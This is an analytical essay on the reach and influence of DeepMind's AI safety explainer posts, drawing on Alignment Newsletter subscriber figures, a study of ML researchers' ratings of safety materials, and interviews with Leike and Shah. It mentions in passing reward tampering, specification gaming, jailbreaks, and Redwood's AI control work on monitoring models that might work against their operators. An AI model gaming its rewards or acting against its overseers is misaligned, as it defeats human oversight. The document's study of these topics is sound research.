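Reading the works that used the posts still turns up citations. At least five works credit the September 2018 post or its scheme: two from DeepMind, Ward's essay, CSET's study of research clusters, and the review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh. These five should not be compared with the 50 in Scopus, because the two numbers concern different works and five is only a minimum.

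Citation counts can also leave out people who used a post. Lindner and colleagues, for example, credited the side-effects post in their slides but not in their paper.

Another reader, who had read Carey and colleagues' January 2020 paper that morning, linked to it on the forums and called the accompanying Medium post a good introduction to the ideas. This is one of the few cases where somebody clearly read both a paper and its explainer and said the explainer helped. That reading left no citation, and an RL researcher who shared an explainer in a lab's chat or argued about it on Reddit's machine learning board wouldn't have left one either.

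### The newsletter as a second channel

Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* emailed summaries of explainers, which let many people learn their contents without opening Medium. Richard Ngo, one of the newsletter's writers, summarized the September 2018 post. Issue 71 took its headline from current-RF optimization, the remedy proposed in the post on reward tampering.

Issue 71 and the issue on recursive reward modeling drew no comments on LessWrong, but this was normal for the newsletter. Shah's index on the site shows no comments for 34 of the first 52 issues. People who read the newsletter by email had no obvious place to reply. In 2019 Shah estimated that somebody commented on the content about once every three or four weeks.

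The email figures are more useful. *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (Shah, 2021) gives subscriber numbers and average rates for two dates. The approximate numbers of people clicking are calculated from those rates.

| | April 2019 | Early 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Opened an issue | Just over 50%, or about 450 people | 39%, or about 950 people |
| Clicked a link | 10–15%, or about 90 to 130 people | 4%, or about 100 people |

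The number of people opening an issue roughly doubled, but the number clicking on anything hardly changed. The reasons Shah offered included people losing interest, each issue having fewer items, and the summaries becoming better substitutes for the originals. Early summaries were often what Shah called "advertisements", which gave a problem and a result so that readers could decide whether to read the paper. Over time Shah wrote more "explanations", which also covered the main insight and defined the jargon.

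If about a hundred people clicked any link in a typical issue, probably fewer than that went from issue 71 to the tampering explainer on Medium. Several times as many would have seen Flo's summary and Shah's objection about *Baba Is You*, since the newsletter usually printed an opinion below the summary. Shah thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's most important feature, because researchers tend to be too positive about their own work.

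The subscribers were a more varied group than the forums' commenters. The list had 889 subscribers in 2019, but Shah thought there were only 100 or 200 technical safety researchers and people working on strategy and policy. To find out who the others were, Shah looked up 25 subscribers at random. Four belonged to the community concerned with existential risk, and two were AI researchers sympathetic to it. Six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in the subject. The rest were students, people at AI start-ups, people with a general interest, and five Shah couldn't easily find.

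If the proportion was six in 25 across the whole list, about 210 subscribers were researchers from outside the field. Because the sample was so small, the true number could plausibly have been anywhere from 100 to 390. Shah couldn't tell why most of these people had subscribed, and some may not have worked in machine learning. This is still better evidence of an outside research audience than anything in the forum threads, but it concerns the summaries, not the explainers.

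Shah's newsletter had more than 2,600 subscribers by May 2022. Its selection had also become more personal by then. In the 2021 retrospective, Shah wrote that he chose articles partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment, and advised readers not to treat inclusion as a judgement on anyone's work. An article's appearance in the newsletter is therefore evidence that Shah thought safety researchers should know about it, but not that RL researchers were interested in it.

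### What machine learning researchers liked

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling* (Gates and Burns, 2022) was a pilot study of people who, unlike newsletter subscribers, mostly hadn't chosen to receive safety writing. Vael Gates and Collin Burns picked authors at random from the 2021 editions of three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They asked these researchers to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety and rate each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

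Combining the three ratings, Gates and Burns ranked the materials as follows:

1. *More is Different for AI*, the opening posts of a blog series by Jacob Steinhardt
2. A talk by Gates on what AI researchers think about current and future AI
3. Sam Bowman's case for language researchers to engage with safety
4. John Schulman's *Frequent arguments about alignment*
5. Stuart Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, from 2014
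6. A 2019 talk by Paul Christiano on current work in alignment
7. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard with deep learning
8. A talk by Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI

The researchers tended to prefer technical material written by and for machine learning researchers. In written comments, they asked for empirical evidence and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. The three pieces at the bottom of the list were popular among effective altruists, who had done much to promote work on AI risk. Gates and Burns concluded that the field needed more short technical primers and more collections of problems that machine learning researchers could start on straight away.

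DeepMind had been publishing short technical primers since 2018. None of the eight texts in the study was a DeepMind explainer, so the study supports the general approach but not DeepMind's posts in particular. Judging by the complaints, *Specification gaming* would probably have done well, since it mostly describes things that real systems did. The tampering work might have done worse, because it relied on reasoning about arbitrarily capable agents rather than training any.

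The sample was small: according to Gates and Burns, 28 people rated most of the texts, and 29 or 30 rated a few. If the ratings for one text had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of 28 ratings would be uncertain by a little over half a point in either direction, so the order of neighbouring texts in the ranking may be due to chance. The gap between Steinhardt and Carlsmith is more reliable, because Steinhardt came first and Carlsmith last, or joint last, on all three questions.

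Forum readers pointed out that nobody had asked the researchers whether a text had changed their minds. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and don't explicitly argue that AI could be an existential risk. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy them and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment was a real area of research. Gates agreed that the texts differed in content as well as presentation, and that there was no data on what people thought afterwards. Koen Holtman had similarly complained that an RL researcher could accept everything in *Specification gaming* without finding anything to do.

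Readers disagreed about whether this was a fault. One defended starting with uncontroversial material because it gets people thinking about a topic, and they may later reach the harder conclusions by themselves. Another was alarmed by the idea of choosing arguments because they persuade people rather than because they are true. The DeepMind posts mostly started with uncontroversial material. A researcher can agree that a robot shouldn't break a vase without having any view on superintelligence. This makes the posts easy to accept, but it also means that agreement with them is weak evidence that anyone took up the team's larger concerns.

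The ratings may also reflect who wrote each text. The researchers could see the authors' names, and one commenter suspected that the same sentence seems insightful from a respected colleague and speculative from a stranger. The commenter suggested repeating the study with the names swapped. Gates thought status probably did matter, but doubted that they would have the money, time or access to researchers to test it. The researchers also knew that Gates, who had not yet paid them, had given one of the talks. Gates didn't think this had much effect because they criticized all the materials freely.

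The study also paid conference authors to read the safety writing, so it shows what they thought of the texts but not whether they would have come across an explainer on Medium on their own.

Conversation may influence researchers more than either. Gates had earlier interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks, and five or six months later 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. That figure is self-reported, and there was no comparison group. An interview is also much harder to ignore than a post, though it is difficult to repeat for thousands of people.

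### Leike's diagnosis and Shah's advice

Jan Leike described the gap between the two audiences in December 2019, when he led DeepMind's agent alignment team. He told the Future of Life Institute that machine learning and long-term safety had historically been "somewhat disjoined". He said machine learning researchers didn't think enough about how people would use what they were building, while safety researchers wrote too many vague blog posts, which others couldn't properly criticize or build on. He added that safety researchers liked to reason from first principles, which sometimes produced new ideas but could mean reinventing old ones.

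Leike wanted safety researchers to learn the literature and jargon of machine learning and to write papers for NeurIPS instead of blog posts. He said that blogs were good for getting some ideas across, and mentioned DeepMind's own, but that a technical paper was the best way to get machine learning researchers to engage with the details.

DeepMind's team only partly followed this advice. Krakovna and colleagues published their later work on side effects at NeurIPS, but the reward modeling and tampering explainers had no supporting paper at a major machine learning conference. Those explainers may have had to do more to reach RL researchers than Leike thought a blog post could.

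Leike also saw benchmarks as a way to connect the communities. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, had driven progress in computer vision because anyone could download it, test a new method and publish the result. A good safety benchmark would give researchers the same reason to work on safety. He thought people underestimated how hard it was to design one, especially for off switches or reward gaming, which need complex environments that are hard to build and learn in. The 2017 gridworlds were a modest attempt, but RL researchers could run them.

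Shah, who by then headed AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gave more specific advice in an interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. Wiblin, the host, recorded it on 4 December 2025. Shah had recently given a talk called "How to theorize so empiricists will listen", and he told Wiblin that the title could equally have been about getting companies to listen.

Shah's starting point was to check whether the intended users care about the problem. For a time, outside researchers published many jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) as proof that companies couldn't align their models. Shah said Google DeepMind hadn't yet tried to stop jailbreaks, because its models weren't capable enough for misuse to worry it much. Once they were, the company wanted such research.

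The work should then offer either a solution or a way of measuring something. Shah thought research that only improved understanding was worth doing, but that a busy company was unlikely to use it. A proposed solution needs tests of whether it works, how much computing power and organizational effort it requires, and how much delay it causes. It should also be as simple as possible. Academics have a reason to make their methods elaborate, since reviewers reward this and can't easily tell when the simple method used for comparison has had too little tuning.

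Shah cited as a success the work of Redwood Research, a safety organization, on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were working against its operators. Google DeepMind had always planned to monitor its models. Redwood added a conceptual distinction between models that can and can't be trusted, and a way to measure and compare the safety and usefulness of monitoring schemes.

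By Shah's standard, the reward modeling, side-effects and tampering posts each offered a solution, and the side-effects post also reported how competing penalties performed in tests. The classification post and *Specification gaming* offered neither a method nor a metric, yet they have the most traceable use, mainly by teachers, policy analysts and reviewers of the literature. Those readers need words and examples more than the buildable methods an engineer would want. Shah was advising people who want a company to adopt their work soon. The early explainers were written with broader aims, so they could succeed without meeting his standard.

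### Why credit is hard to assign

DeepMind usually released an explainer and its paper close together, without a long period when only one was available. Such a period might have shown how much the second one added. The reward modeling paper and post also share a title, so when somebody mentions that title, it may be impossible to tell which one they read.

Team members also repeated this material in talks and interviews. In the December 2019 podcast interview, Leike compared the boat that circles for points with AlphaGo's Move 37. *Specification gaming* used the same two examples four months later. A student who learned the comparison in 2020 could have got it from the post, the podcast or a colleague who knew either one. Leike also explained specification, robustness and assurance to listeners, more than a year after the post that introduced them.

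Some of these channels led back to the blog. The notes for *AI Robot*, a DeepMind podcast episode whose guests included Krakovna and Leike, directed listeners to the company's safety posts. If a listener later used an idea from the blog, credit would be shared among the podcast, the post and the paper.

DeepMind's fame from AlphaGo may also have attracted readers who would have ignored the same text from an unknown blogger. The name-swapping experiment suggested to Gates could separate the effect of the name from that of the writing, but nobody appears to have run it on these posts.

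Hiring hides some of the blog's strongest effects from citation counts. At the end of the interview, Leike invited listeners with machine learning degrees to apply for jobs and internships. If an RL researcher became interested in safety after reading an explainer and then joined the team, that would be about the most successful outcome the blog could have. But the researcher's later citations of the team's work would be self-citations, and removing self-citations would remove this evidence of the blog's influence.

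DeepMind may have some of the missing information. Medium shows writers how many people viewed and read each post, and the team could ask its recruits what they had read before applying. View counts would show how much attention the posts received, but not who read them.

### Where the team published next

The team published more on the forums starting with the full copy of *Specification gaming*, and by August 2024 it was writing for them directly. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) told the Alignment Forum community that they wanted to recap their recent work and help people build on it. Their post scored 222 points, far more than any of the 2018 linkposts, although LessWrong scores from different years aren't strictly comparable.

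The Medium blog continued, but people disagreed about whom it was for. Readers discussed it in the comments under *Announcing*, the forum post that introduced OpenAI's alignment research blog. One thought Google DeepMind's blog was aimed much more at laypeople and mostly shared papers as they came out. This reader suggested that the team try a dedicated website or a Substack newsletter for informal research, but recognized that this would take researchers' time and that Google restricts what its staff can publish.

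A member of the team disagreed about the audience, saying the blog was for safety researchers who didn't have time to read a full paper. The team member noted that one recent post explained "scheming" in a single sentence, which would never work for laypeople. For another post, they distinguished forum readers, who were heavily involved in AGI safety, from Medium readers, who came from machine learning and had some interest in reward hacking or safety. Everitt and Krakovna had described the readers similarly in 2019 and 2020, but the team member's description of the blog as a whole focused more on people already in the field.

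The team member also explained that informal work mostly went elsewhere, and argued that a separate blog would benefit the company more than its readers. The reader who had made the suggestion was convinced and withdrew it.

The team later opened a Substack and used it to publish *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), its first major update in nearly two years. It also posted the text on the Alignment Forum. Shah and Farquhar didn't explain why the team chose Substack, but they said its work now focused more on "landing things in production", meaning getting safety measures into Google's models. That change may have affected what the team wanted from a blog, though they didn't connect the two.

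Their examples of influence depended much less on explainers. Many people had believed that a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, was too unreliable to be worth monitoring. Shah and Farquhar thought their team had helped change this view. They had argued that a model needs to write out its reasoning on a hard enough task, so the text must contain useful information. They put that argument in a position paper with several other organizations, then tested it in their own paper. The team had also released tools for studying Google's open models and advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years.

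The claim about changing the field's view is the team's own impression. It also has the same attribution problem as the explainers, because several organizations signed the position paper. But a joint paper reaches the readers of every group that signs it, and advising puts the team in direct contact with the people who do the work.

In a comment on the Substack version, a systems integration engineer with a background in networking asked about working with the team and offered a theory of alignment based on human autonomy. The engineer wrote that the theory would, among other advantages, reduce incentives for specification gaming. It is unknown where the engineer had learned the term.
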